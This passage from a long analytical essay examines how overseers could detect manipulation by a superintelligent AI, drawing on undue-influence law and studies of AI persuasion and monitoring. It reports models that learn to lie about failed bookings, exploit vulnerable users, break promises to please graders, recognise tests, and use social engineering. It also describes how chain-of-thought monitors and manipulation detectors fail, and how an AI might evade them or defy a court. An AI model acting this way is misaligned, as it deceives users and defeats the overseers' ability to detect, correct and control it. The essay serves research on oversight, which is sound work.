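(0.30 × 0.10) / (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 0.40

That is not enough to show that manipulation was more likely than not. But suppose 80% of honest AIs could produce good evidence of independent advice, and only 20% of manipulative ones could. The inspector's estimate should then rise to about 73% if the AI fails to produce it, and fall to about 14% if it succeeds. Asking the AI to explain itself therefore gives her further evidence about whether it is manipulative.

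Like any indicator, this one is useful only if manipulative AIs find it harder to pass than honest ones do. An AI that had chosen the outside engineers, or influenced them for years, might pass as easily as an honest one. In that case, the inspector's estimate would stay at 40%.

A court could reasonably set the transfer aside even at a 40% chance of manipulation, if the parties had adopted Cotton's protective version of the rule. Suppose wrongly undoing an honest transfer does the town 1 unit of harm, through higher bills and leakier pipes, while leaving a manipulated one in place does 10. At 40%, undoing the transfer has an expected harm of 0.6, and leaving it in place has an expected harm of 4. Undoing it is the better choice whenever the chance of manipulation is above 1 in 11 (about 9%). That would seem harsh on an honest AI, but most towns could cope with a small rise in the price of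 water.

### Taking it back

If the inspector wins, the court will normally try to return both sides to where they were before the transfer. In *Evans v Lloyd*, the judge noted that a court setting gifts aside could make an allowance for the recipients' work, so the town might have to pay the AI for new pumps. Miss Allcard's sisterhood could have handed back whatever railway stock it still held, but some of the town's losses would be harder to reverse. The human engineers may have retired, and the AI may have removed the manual valves as obsolete.

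Courts also rely on bailiffs and police to enforce their orders, which is why a bank that loses a case gives up its claim to the house. An AI that controls the water supply could refuse to obey, and the town might have only a few days' water in its tanks. The parties would therefore have to protect the remedy before any transfer. They could keep the manual valves, go on training engineers, and require humans to run the whole system without the AI for one week every year. If the AI gave reasons to cancel that week, the inspector would have grounds to investigate.

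Under the reasoning in *Evans v Lloyd*, the time limit for bringing a claim might not start to run until the AI stopped advising the town, which might never happen. This would protect residents who had not yet recognised the influence. But the transfer would remain open to challenge, so the AI might not build a reservoir that a court could take away in year 25. A compromise would be to have outsiders review the transfer on a fixed date and make it final if they upheld it.

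### When everyone trusts the same adviser

The doctrine works partly because most people have little influence over each other. A superintelligent AI would have influence over nearly everyone who used it, so requiring a trusting relationship would rule out almost no cases. A court would have to rely on the second requirement alone to distinguish the water system from the millions of harmless things people did on the AI's advice.

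Lindley's version of that requirement was that "ordinary motives on which ordinary men act" should explain a gift. What counts as ordinary can change, and a town giving away its waterworks would be less surprising once two hundred others had done it. An AI could start with towns that had unusually good reasons for a transfer, such as a bankrupt water company, so that later transfers by other towns would look normal. The court would need to compare each transfer with what towns did before the AI arrived, though some departures from old practice would be sensible.

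Judges can also be too suspicious. Allen argues that the test treats religious donors unfairly, because a gift that makes no sense to a judge may make sense to a believer. In 1887 English society deeply distrusted religious sisterhoods, and Allen thinks Miss Skinner had very little chance of keeping the gifts. A judge who disliked AI might likewise treat any town's trust in it as proof that something was wrong. The parties could reduce both problems by listing in advance the transfers that must always be explained. The list might cover control of water, power, money or the police, any limit on people's ability to switch the AI off, and any transfer without an end date.

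The judges in *Allcard* were independent of Miss Skinner. A judge who had relied on the town's AI for legal research for ten years would be much less detached from it, and so would the solicitors and engineers who advised the council. This problem affects every kind of checker. In *Etridge*, Lord Nicholls let the same solicitor act for both husband and wife, mainly to save money. It would be a mistake to allow this when one of the clients was a superintelligent AI.

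A more basic limit is that the doctrine applies only to transactions. If the AI persuaded residents to despise the next town, or to lose interest in local politics, but asked for nothing, a court would have no transfer to examine. A court could judge a national vote to let an AI set the budget only if the agreement treated votes that gave the AI power as transactions. Those votes probably matter most, but people might also care about keeping their own opinions for its own sake.

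An AI might also try to avoid the presumption by arranging for someone else to gain, for example by persuading the council to sell the waterworks to a company the AI secretly favoured. *Etridge* offers some help, because in that case the husband had the influence and the bank got the benefit. The agreement could similarly require any company that bought an essential service on the AI's advice to make sure the town had independent advice first.

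### Advice and waiting periods as duties

Because courts find influence hard to detect, they have often focused on how people should conduct important transactions. The *Odorizzi* judges described how the school district could have behaved properly. The superintendent would have waited a day or two, called the teacher to the office during business hours and explained the options. He would have told the teacher to feel free to consult anyone he liked, and let him think it over until the next day. The judges thought a complaint about excessive pressure would then have been extremely unlikely.

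They also discussed an earlier case in which four members of a dead man's family visited his pregnant widow within two days of the funeral and persuaded her to sign over her share of his estate to his children from a previous marriage. The court observed that the signing could have waited for weeks without harming anyone, and inferred that the relatives had chosen the moment because she was weak. A compulsory waiting period would have prevented them from getting her signature at that moment, without requiring anyone to prove their motives.

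An agreement with an AI could require such precautions for every transfer on the list. The council would choose its own advisers from outside the region, and the AI would have to give them any records they requested. The advisers would meet the councillors without the AI present and explain what the town would lose and whether it could ever get the waterworks back. The inspector could find that the AI had skipped a step without having to decide whether it had manipulated anyone.

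How long the council should wait depends on what the wait is for. A night's sleep helps someone who is exhausted, and a few weeks may help a widow. Neither would do much to counter ten years of influence if the AI kept talking to people, so the AI should have to stop discussing the transfer during the waiting period.

Suppose support for the transfer was 45%, and a recent campaign by the AI raised it to 55%. If 40% of the gain survived a month of silence from the AI, roughly as in the experiment with GPT-4o and political opinions, support would fall to 49% and the proposal would narrowly fail. But trust built up over ten years would probably fade much more slowly, and residents would still see the AI's good work every time they turned on a tap. A longer wait would also do harm if the old pipes were leaking or unsafe.

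The parties could deal better with slow influence by limiting each transfer to five years. The council would have to take fresh advice and vote to renew the transfer each time, or it would lapse. The AI might still win every renewal, honestly or otherwise, but the town could let the transfer lapse without a court's permission.

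## The view that the AI should be examined rather than the people

Most of what a checker can observe in people can be explained with or without manipulation. She might do better to examine what the AI's training rewarded, why it chose its words and what records it left. This could settle cases where the answer depends on the AI's purpose, such as when it finds Piet a seat on a hospital board because it has predicted what he will conclude there.

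### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) breaks manipulation by an AI into four parts. The AI has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. It has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will serve some objective, whether or not it is conscious. Its influence is covert to the extent that people are unaware of how it is trying to change them. On one definition, it causes harm if people end up worse off than they would have been without its action.

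They give the example of someone who doesn't want you to board a plane and tells you about recent crashes, all of which really happened. An AI selling train tickets might do the same to a traveller. A checker could find the AI's incentive in its training records if they show that it was rewarded for each ticket sold. To establish intent, the checker could test whether the AI also mentions crashes to people who already have a train ticket. The checker could also ask the traveller whether she knew why the AI brought up crashes, though people often misunderstand such systems, and the question itself may lead them to say that the AI influenced them. Harm is harder to judge, because the traveller arrived six hours later than she would have by plane but enjoyed the view from the train.

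An AI may have an incentive to manipulate people and never act on it. It may also manipulate them without any incentive, because it has learned to do so from novels and web pages, so a checker needs to look at the training data as well as the reward. If the definition of manipulation left out intent, it would cover an AI that hit on a harmful trick once while trying things at random. Some researchers avoid judging harm by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, but Carroll and colleagues object that this would include an AI that arranges maths exercises to help pupils learn.

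### An incentive that runs through people's preferences

Consider an AI that runs a town's buses and earns reward according to how highly residents rate the service. Its actions can affect the rating in two ways:

action → number of buses → rating → reward

action → what residents want → rating → reward

*Agent Incentives* (2021) calls a drawing of this kind a causal influence diagram. It proves that an AI can have an incentive to control something as a means to reward only if a chain of arrows runs from the AI's decision, through that thing, to the reward. The second chain above runs through people's preferences, so the AI can gain by changing what residents want, even if the buses stay the same.

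Suppose the rating is out of 10 and depends on what share of the buses residents want are actually running. They want six an hour and get three, so the rating is 5. With a year's work, the AI could add a fourth bus an hour and raise the rating to 6.7, or persuade residents that three an hour is enough and raise it to 10. Nobody told the AI to change anyone's mind, but doing so would raise the rating more than adding a bus would.

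Carroll and colleagues made the same point in their 2024 work on changing preferences, using the examples of Bob and the conspiracy theories and of Alice. Alice asked her AI assistant to help her eat healthily, but it can satisfy her more by soothing her worries about her health.

*Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a simulation in which a recommender system learned to polarise users with its early recommendations, because it could then please them more consistently. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) points out that a system with such an incentive may fail to act on it because of limited capacity, insufficient training or chance. A superintelligent AI would probably not lack the capacity, so a checker who finds this incentive in its training should take it more seriously than in a weaker system.

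### Taking the path out of the objective

For a system that earns reward from clicks, *Agent Incentives* suggests training a separate model of what users originally wanted and rewarding the system for the clicks that this model predicts. The bus AI would similarly earn its reward from the rating that residents would have given at the start. Persuading them to want three buses would leave that rating at 5, while a fourth bus would raise it to 6.7, so the AI would work on the buses.

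Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise the idea. They call a part of the world "delicate" if we can't easily specify what it should be like and deliberate action could easily do harm there. A person's political beliefs might be an example. They reward the AI only for effects that do not pass through the delicate part.

In one illustration, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent could push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him. An agent with the altered objective scores its plans as though he were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing him and takes the long path. If he ends up in the river by accident, it takes the short path. A bus AI built this way could adapt if residents took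 up cycling and wanted fewer buses, whereas an AI tied permanently to their original wishes could not.

The altered objective removes the AI's incentive to change people, but its actions may still change them as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues simulated a recommender whose users became more interested in whatever it showed them. Removing the incentive slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift. A recommender that shows a user the articles he finds most interesting can radicalise him if those articles also tend to be radicalising.

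It may also be difficult to confirm that designers have removed the path. *Discovering Agents* (2022) examines the proposal to reward predicted clicks and finds that the same diagram can describe two different systems. If designers train the model of users on past data in the usual way, its predictions may include the effects of recommendations on users' opinions, and the system may again adapt to how it can influence them. A checker would therefore need to know how the designers built the model. Farquhar and colleagues' method also requires an estimate of how people's preferences would develop by default, which brings back the baseline problem.

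If a checker confirmed that the path was gone, that would be good evidence that training had not rewarded the AI for changing people's values. It would be strong evidence that the AI complied with a clause about its purposes, but much weaker evidence that it complied with a limit on how far people's preferences may move.

### What AIs have learned from training on approval

Training does not always produce the goals that designers intended, so a checker also needs to know what a trained AI has learned to do. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to earn good ratings from users simulated by other models. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users tended to rate the model badly if it admitted this, so it learned to tell them that the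 booking had gone through. In another, users were wondering whether to try something harmful, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks.

For someone checking a model, the most worrying result came from a therapy setting where only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users and gave them that encouragement, while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between this model and the original. When Williams and colleagues let the model reason in writing before it replied, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

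Reading a few conversations at random might not have exposed this behaviour. A checker who read one conversation from each of 100 randomly chosen users would see two of the vulnerable users on average, and would have a 13% chance of seeing none:

0.98^100 ≈ 0.13

She would do better to pick out users who seemed isolated, gullible or dependent on the AI.

The experiment by Williams and colleagues shows that developers can produce a manipulative AI without intending to. It does not show how often real users would produce the same result, because the simulated ratings were designed to reward manipulation. Adding ordinary safety training helped little in the therapy setting, even though it improved the model's scores on some standard tests.

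More recent evidence concerns models that learn to please whatever scores them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the automated grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

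The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The grader's supposed preference therefore made a difference of 78 percentage points late in training, up from 16 early on.

This experiment did not test whether the models would manipulate people. But inspectors also grade the AI, and an agreement might well reward it for passing their inspections. An AI that had learned to please its graders would then try to satisfy the inspectors, whether or not it kept its promise to everyone else.

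### Conversation logs

A complete log would show what the AI said, when and to whom. That may be enough to enforce a ban on lying or nagging. The log could also show that the AI had told its firm supporters about its forecasting errors but never mentioned them to undecided voters. Documents have exposed some human propaganda campaigns, but the most useful documents recorded the campaigners' plans as well as their messages.

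Conversation logs usually leave out the AI's reasons. Højmark and colleagues explain that a model pursuing the grader's approval behaves exactly like one pursuing the intended goal, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Likewise, the careless AI described earlier, which gave voters full information only because that worked best on them, could leave the same logs as an honest AI until a misleading answer worked better. Until then, software that scans only the text for manipulation could not tell the two apart.

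A checker could learn more by running copies of the AI. *Discovering Agents* defines an agent roughly as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently, and Carroll and colleagues suggest using this idea to measure intent. For example, the checker could replay 1,000 conversations about the budget and change one detail in half of them, so that the person has emigrated and can no longer vote. Suppose the AI mentions the ministers' overspending to 60% of voters and 20% of emigrants. It could reply that the subject matters more to people who can vote. But then it should also mention its own forecasting errors more often to voters. If it mentions those to 5% of each group, relevance does not explain the pattern, and the AI is probably choosing facts for their effect on the vote.

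The test works only if the AI treats the replays like real conversations. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognised tests of their motives, which is one reason they changed the models' beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's preferences in the prompt.

Keeping complete logs would also be dangerous, because a record of everything people had told the AI for twenty years would be very useful to anyone else who wanted to manipulate them. An outside body could hold the encrypted logs and decrypt only the conversations needed for an inspection.

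### Stated reasoning and internal activity

Many AIs write out their reasoning before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring this text for signs that an AI intends to misbehave, but warns that the method misses some misbehaviour and may not keep working. The therapy model shows one difficulty, because a checker who searched its reasoning for ill will would have found mostly concern for the user. Checkers should look for plans to withhold facts or exploit a weakness, even when the stated motive is kind.

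The reasoning may also be incomplete. In tests on two versions of o3, Højmark and colleagues found explicit reasoning about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts, but actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. So at least 7% of the transcripts contained an action aimed at the grader but no explicit reasoning about it.

This kind of evidence is getting weaker. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in December, reports that many of the properties that make AIs possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. For example, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. Earlier models in the tests had managed only problems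 that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes.

Choosing which fact to mention to a voter may take less thought than a 40-minute maths problem, although it is a different skill. A superintelligent AI could probably make that choice without writing out its reasoning, so a checker should not treat innocent-looking written reasoning as strong evidence that the AI isn't manipulating the voter.

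Interpretability researchers study an AI's internal activity directly. Carroll and colleagues mention evidence that language models trained only on transcripts of a board game learned to represent the positions on the board. If researchers could find where an AI represents a voter's beliefs and her likely vote, they could test whether it uses those representations to choose its words. But an AI may not use the same concepts as people. It might not represent her beliefs and desires separately, and its planning might not look like planning to influence anyone.

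Even a good detector of manipulative planning would produce many false alarms. Suppose it catches 90% of manipulative remarks and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and that one remark in 10,000 is manipulative. Among a million remarks, it would flag 90 of the 100 manipulative ones and about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. A checker could learn more by comparing topics. If the detector flagged 1% of remarks about train times but 3% of remarks about the AI's own powers, she would have reason to investigate. Before that, she should run the detector on a simpler AI that she trusts, in case it flags political topics like this one even when the remarks are honest.

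Most of these tests would require the AI's training records, working copies of it or access to its internal activity. Developers have these for their own models today, but humans dealing with a superintelligent AI might have to secure them in the agreement. An honest AI could reasonably worry that inspectors would use a copy to learn how to control it, and it might ask for limits on what they could do. If it refused access whatever the terms, the inspectors could count that against it, as a court may when someone who received a large gift declines to explain it.

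## Do influenced people notice, and do they object?

Psychologists have long tested how well people know the causes of their own choices, and researchers have recently run similar tests with chatbots. Most participants did not notice that they had been influenced, and many gave high ratings to an AI that had misled them. If people could usually tell when an AI had steered them, a checker could learn a lot by asking them and might not need the AI's training records at all. Asking may still be of some use, because a minority of participants did notice.

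### Explaining choices they never made

In 2005 the Swedish psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published an experiment on what they called choice blindness. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had picked and asked why they had picked it. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand them the other photograph instead.

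People spotted the switch at the time in only 13% of those rounds. The figure rose to 26% when it included people who said afterwards that something had seemed odd. The rest explained a choice they had not made, and some gave reasons that could only apply to the wrong photograph, such as liking the woman's earrings. When people who had noticed nothing were later asked whether they would spot a trick like this, 84% thought they would.

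Hall, Johansson and colleagues tried something similar with politics before the 2010 Swedish election. They gave 162 voters a survey on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, secretly altered the answers to put each voter in the opposite coalition, and asked the voters to justify the altered answers. The voters detected no more than 22% of the alterations, and 92% accepted the altered overall score as their own. Afterwards 48% were willing to consider switching coalitions, whereas ordinary polls had found at most 10% open to this.

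The experimenters deceived these voters about what the voters had said, but did not persuade them, since the voters supplied all the arguments themselves. Some may have gone along out of politeness, and those who considered switching might not have voted that way. Still, the experiments suggest that a fluent explanation is weak evidence about what caused a view, and Piet, whom the AI steered against self-government, can explain his view as well as Hanna can explain hers.

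The Swedish election study also gives checkers a reason to keep citizens' yearly statements of their values away from the AI. If the AI stored them, it could alter what people had said one year, and the next year those people might defend the altered statements as views they had always held.

### Steering that feels like help

In two experiments at Cornell Tech, more than 2,500 people wrote short essays on subjects such as standardised testing while an AI autocomplete tool suggested sentence endings that favoured one side. The writers could reject or rephrase the suggestions, but their own opinions still moved towards that side, and most of them did not notice, The Transmitter reports. This was closer to manipulation than to persuasion, because the tool appeared to be there to save typing and offered no open argument.

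Shoppers also fail to notice commercial steering. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book using either a search engine or a conversational AI, and secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. People who talked to the AI chose a sponsored book 61.2% of the time, compared with 22.4% for those who used the search engine, and the vast majority detected no steering. Salvi and colleagues call this persuasion, but a clause against hidden influence would cover the cases where the AI hid why it was recommending a book.

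In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested AIs whose goals were harmful as well as hidden. They gave 233 people either financial problems, such as what to buy, or emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI, and rated them again. One group talked to a neutral AI whose goal was to help. The second group's AI had a hidden goal of getting them to choose a particular harmful option. The third group's AI had the same kind of goal, plus a set of psychological tactics such as charm and guilt trips.

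| Problem and type of AI | Switched to a harmful option | Found the AI helpful | Mentioned signs of a hidden motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial, neutral | 28.3% | 97.5% | 0% |
| Financial, hidden goal | 61.4% | 86.8% | 13.2% |
| Financial, hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 78.9% | 28.9% |
| Emotional, neutral | 12.8% | 87.1% | 2.5% |
| Emotional, hidden goal | 42.3% | 86.4% | 8.1% |
| Emotional, hidden goal and tactics | 41.5% | 75.6% | 9.7% |

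The paper's abstract gives somewhat different financial figures, 35.8% for the neutral AI and 62.3% for the one with only a hidden goal, but the gap is still large. This was manipulation by almost any definition, yet most of the people it affected were satisfied. Suppose a checker thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI is manipulative, and then one person with a financial problem tells her it was helpful. Based on these figures, she should lower her estimate only to 9%.

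Complaints were rarer but more informative. Sabour and colleagues did not ask people whether they suspected a hidden motive, so the last column counts only those who raised it themselves. For emotional problems, 8.1% did so when the AI had a hidden goal and 2.5% when it was neutral. Each group had only about 40 people, so 2.5% is a single person. But if those rates held among 1,000 users, a manipulative AI would draw about 81 complaints and a neutral one about 25. A checker could easily tell these apart, even though more than nine in ten manipulated users would have said nothing.

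An overseer who relies on complaints to detect manipulation would first need to know how many complaints an honest AI draws. She might learn this from people who use a simpler assistant that she trusts. Her method would also depend on the manipulator being clumsy. In one study, giving a manipulative AI explicit tactics more than doubled the share of people with financial problems who mentioned a hidden motive. The tactics moved people's ratings somewhat further, but people switched to harmful options about as often as before. An AI that wanted to avoid complaints could therefore leave out the better-known tactics and lose little influence.

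### High marks for misleading answers

People may approve of an AI even while it lies to them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models discuss a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The researchers told the models to argue against the theory in some conversations and for it in others, and allowed them to lie. Arguing against a conspiracy theory with accurate evidence is persuasion, while lying to promote one is manipulation. The models changed people's beliefs substantially in both directions.

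Participants rated the AI that promoted the conspiracy theory as more informative and more collaborative than the one that argued against it, and they reported more trust in AI afterwards. A checker who treated good ratings as a sign of honesty would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Participants did give up the false beliefs when someone corrected them later, and the AI became much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories when its instructions required it to be accurate.

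Flattery also earns good ratings. The Transmitter describes a study in the journal *Science* in which 11 AI models affirmed users' positions nearly 50% more often than human respondents did. Participants trusted the flattering answers more and were more likely to come back for others. They often called the AI "objective", "fair" or "honest" when it had only repeated their own views. Flattery is not always manipulation, because a model can flatter people without an ulterior goal. But an AI could also use flattery to build up trust for later use, and its users would tell anyone checking for manipulation that it was objective.

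*Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage*, a study by Anthropic and University of Toronto researchers, examined about 1.5 million real, anonymised conversations with Claude models for signs that the AI might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Tech Digest reports that one conversation in 1,300 showed signs of distorting someone's picture of reality, and one in 6,000 showed signs of nudging someone into decisions that did not fit their values. Those rates amount to about 1,150 and 250 conversations.

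Users rated conversations with this potential for harm higher than others. Ratings fell below average when users appeared to have acted against their values, but users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated their conversations favourably. Anthropic was not counting manipulation, since a model can reinforce a false belief just by agreeing with it. Still, the ratings suggest that people object when they regret something they have done. A voter who has given the AI control of the budget may have nothing to regret as long as the budget is in order.

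A checker might learn more by asking people what they enjoy as well as what they approve of. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025) described long-running studies in which people sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less. People became most attached to companions that acted moderately eager for a relationship. A growing gap between how much people use an AI and how much they enjoy it would be worth investigating, although ordinary habit could also cause it. A superintelligent AI could probably avoid this gap by keeping its company enjoyable.

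### Software that looks for manipulation

If people miss manipulation in conversation, software that reads the transcripts might find it. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and gave a 0-to-100 rating to a related statement, such as that investing more money is generally good even at high risk. They then talked with GPT-4o for five to ten turns and rated the statement again. In some conversations the AI had no hidden goal, while in others it secretly pursued either a harmful goal, such as selling something, or one meant to benefit the user.

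Shen and colleagues ran several existing methods for detecting manipulation, deception or persuasion on all the transcripts. Eight of the nine resulting scores had no significant relationship with how far people's beliefs moved. The ninth, a general rating of how persuasive the AI was, had a correlation of 0.137 with the size of the change, so it accounted for about 2% of the variation.

The detectors may still be good at finding manipulative language. A guilt trip may leave its target unmoved, and a quiet suggestion can change someone's mind without setting off any detector. *Can AI Subtly Manipulate Your Decisions?*, by SuanNi, reports that a Google DeepMind study of more than 10,000 people found that using manipulative tactics more often did not guarantee success. A checker enforcing an agreement's ban on certain tactics therefore needs different tools from one enforcing a limit on how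 far people's preferences may move.

Shen and colleagues also asked four AI models to read each conversation and predict the change in the person's belief directly. The predictions had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 with the true changes, much better than the detectors. But the best model's typical error was 20 points, compared with about 22 for guessing the average change for everyone. Giving the models personality scores and other details about the people hardly helped. Three of the four models also did about equally well whether or not the AI had been manipulative, so a checker could not tell from a predicted change which kind of influence had caused it.

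### Telling people what the AI wants

General warnings about an AI's bias often do little. In the Cornell Tech experiments, telling writers before or after they wrote that the autocomplete was biased made no difference to their opinions. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) cites a similar finding by Fisher and colleagues, that recognising a chatbot's political bias does little to weaken its effect. Its own experiment on defence spending found that people with strong views often resisted a chatbot's argument or moved the other way. So people may visibly object if the influencer misjudges them, but a superintelligent AI would seldom make that mistake.

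More specific warnings seem to work better. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot argued for one of 60 positions on British policy. A label alone had little effect. But when people first saw a card that disclosed the chatbot's intention to persuade them and showed its exact instructions, the chatbot persuaded them less, by an estimated 2 points or more on each of the 60 issues. Its arguments may have been good, so this was not necessarily manipulation, but some of its effect depended on people not knowing its purpose.

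*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, October 2026) tested warnings about clear manipulation. In the study, 488 Americans asked an AI for advice while it secretly steered them towards a harmful view, for example that they should take big financial risks. About half saw a notice after the AI's third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, the interface tagged suspicious replies for them, and they could open a tag to see the phrase in question, the tactic and the hidden goal it might serve. People without these warnings moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the AI's view, compared with 3.3 points for people who had them.

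This is close to the disclosure experiment suggested earlier to test whether influence depends on concealment. Most of the influence here evidently did. But both groups talked to the same manipulative AI, so the experiment cannot show whether the warnings made people better judges or just more suspicious. People might reject an honest AI's good advice just as readily if it came with the same warnings.

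The interface also used information that a real checker would lack. The AI planned each reply in advance, and the interface took the tactic and the hidden goal from that plan. A manipulative superintelligent AI could hide its plan or write a misleading one. When two researchers tried to label 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed with each other only moderately, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them at all. This low agreement fits the earlier argument that defenders lack a clear test to train on.

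Self-reports from the participants who got no warnings again revealed little about the AI's influence. On average, these participants rated their trust in the AI's intentions at 5.0 out of 7. Their confidence in their beliefs rose by about 11 points out of 100, but so did the confidence of participants who got warnings. A rise in confidence therefore didn't indicate how far the AI had shifted someone's views.

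Even people who got warnings seldom objected to what the AI was doing. They challenged its motives in fewer than 5% of their messages, and about 40% of their messages showed no resistance. People who went along with the AI more often tended to move further towards its goal. They may have been easier to persuade from the start, so the correlation does not show that arguing back protects people.

### How large the effects are

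Unnoticed influence matters less if it hardly changes anyone's mind. Most of the best evidence on how much AI changes minds comes from studies of persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of its four experiments, an AI or a human argued for a position on British policy. AI moved opinion by about 14 points out of 100 in the first two experiments, compared with a non-political chat. Elite debaters moved it by 8.3 points, and professional canvassers moved it by 6.9 in the third experiment. In the fourth, AI raised over three times as much extra money for charity as canvassers did.

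AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Its advantage depended on the number of claims, whether or not they were accurate.

The listeners were bad at noticing errors. The proportion of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with listeners feeling that they had learned a lot. The researchers asked the AI to persuade people with information and did not ask it to lie, so this was not a test of deliberate manipulation. But it suggests that a manipulator could mix in false claims with little risk that its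 audience would object.

Among participants who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, more than a third of the effect remained after a month, and conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a fixed message written by AI. Neither study tested whether daily conversations would sustain these effects.

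In both studies, the AI argued its case openly. An AI that hid its purpose might influence people less in each conversation, because it could not argue so directly. But an AI that teaches children and briefs ministers would have many more conversations in which to influence people.

Covert influence had large effects in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, perhaps because participants wanted advice on unfamiliar problems. Political views that people already hold may be harder to change covertly. A superintelligent AI might therefore have more success steering thousands of small choices on which people have no firm opinion, such as which pumps a town should buy, than changing their politics. Checkers who surveyed only political attitudes would miss this influence.

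Some studies have found AI more persuasive than older methods, but *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen et al., 2025) found practically no difference between conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds. The persuasion was open in both cases, and the model was older than the best ones in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

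In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that changing someone's mind is easier in an experiment than in a campaign, because researchers pay people to talk to a chatbot, while a campaign has to get their attention first. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) goes further and argues that the persuasive power AI shows in studies has not carried over to the real world.

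These are good reasons to doubt that today's chatbots are about to swing elections, but they are less reassuring for a country where an AI already has everyone's attention because it answers their questions all day. A lack of visible effects also isn't strong evidence that nothing has happened, since many participants in these experiments didn't notice what had influenced them.

The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reviews dozens of the institute's studies with more than 80,000 participants. It mentions reports of state-linked groups using AI to create false identities and get jobs in Western companies. In the institute's testing, a model trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge went beyond its instructions and used social engineering on the maintainer of an open-source project to persuade them to accept malicious code. These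 are cases of deception rather than open persuasion, and the review acknowledges that such examples do not show how effective AI influence is.

### What a more capable AI would change

If people miss steering by GPT-4o, they will probably miss it from a superintelligent AI too, since it could do whatever GPT-4o did. But the 29% who saw through an AI using charm and guilt trips might not see through a better one. It could notice who was becoming suspicious and back off, as the AI in the experiment by Smith and colleagues had instructions to do when people resisted. So a lack of complaints about a superintelligent AI is very weak evidence that it isn't manipulating people, though a sudden rise in complaints would still be worrying.

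None of the experiments lasted long enough to show how people's suspicion changes over years. People might become more alert as they get to know an AI's habits, or they might stop looking for signs of influence. The experiments also don't show how people would react if the AI had influenced their friends, newspapers and teachers too, so that nobody around them thought its advice was strange.

Researchers could learn more from a longer experiment, in which volunteers who agreed that they might be deceived would use an AI assistant for six months. The researchers would randomly assign each volunteer an honest assistant, one that openly argued for a harmless goal, such as getting people to choose one brand of tea, or one that pursued the same goal secretly and had been rewarded in training for avoiding suspicion. Every month, they would ask the volunteers what they believed, how satisfied they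 were and whether anything about the assistant bothered them.

At the end, the researchers would tell half of each group that their assistant had been secretly promoting the tea. This would be false for people with the honest assistant. Comparing the two groups would show whether hearing this undoes manipulation specifically or makes people reject any advice. The researchers would then have to tell everyone the truth.

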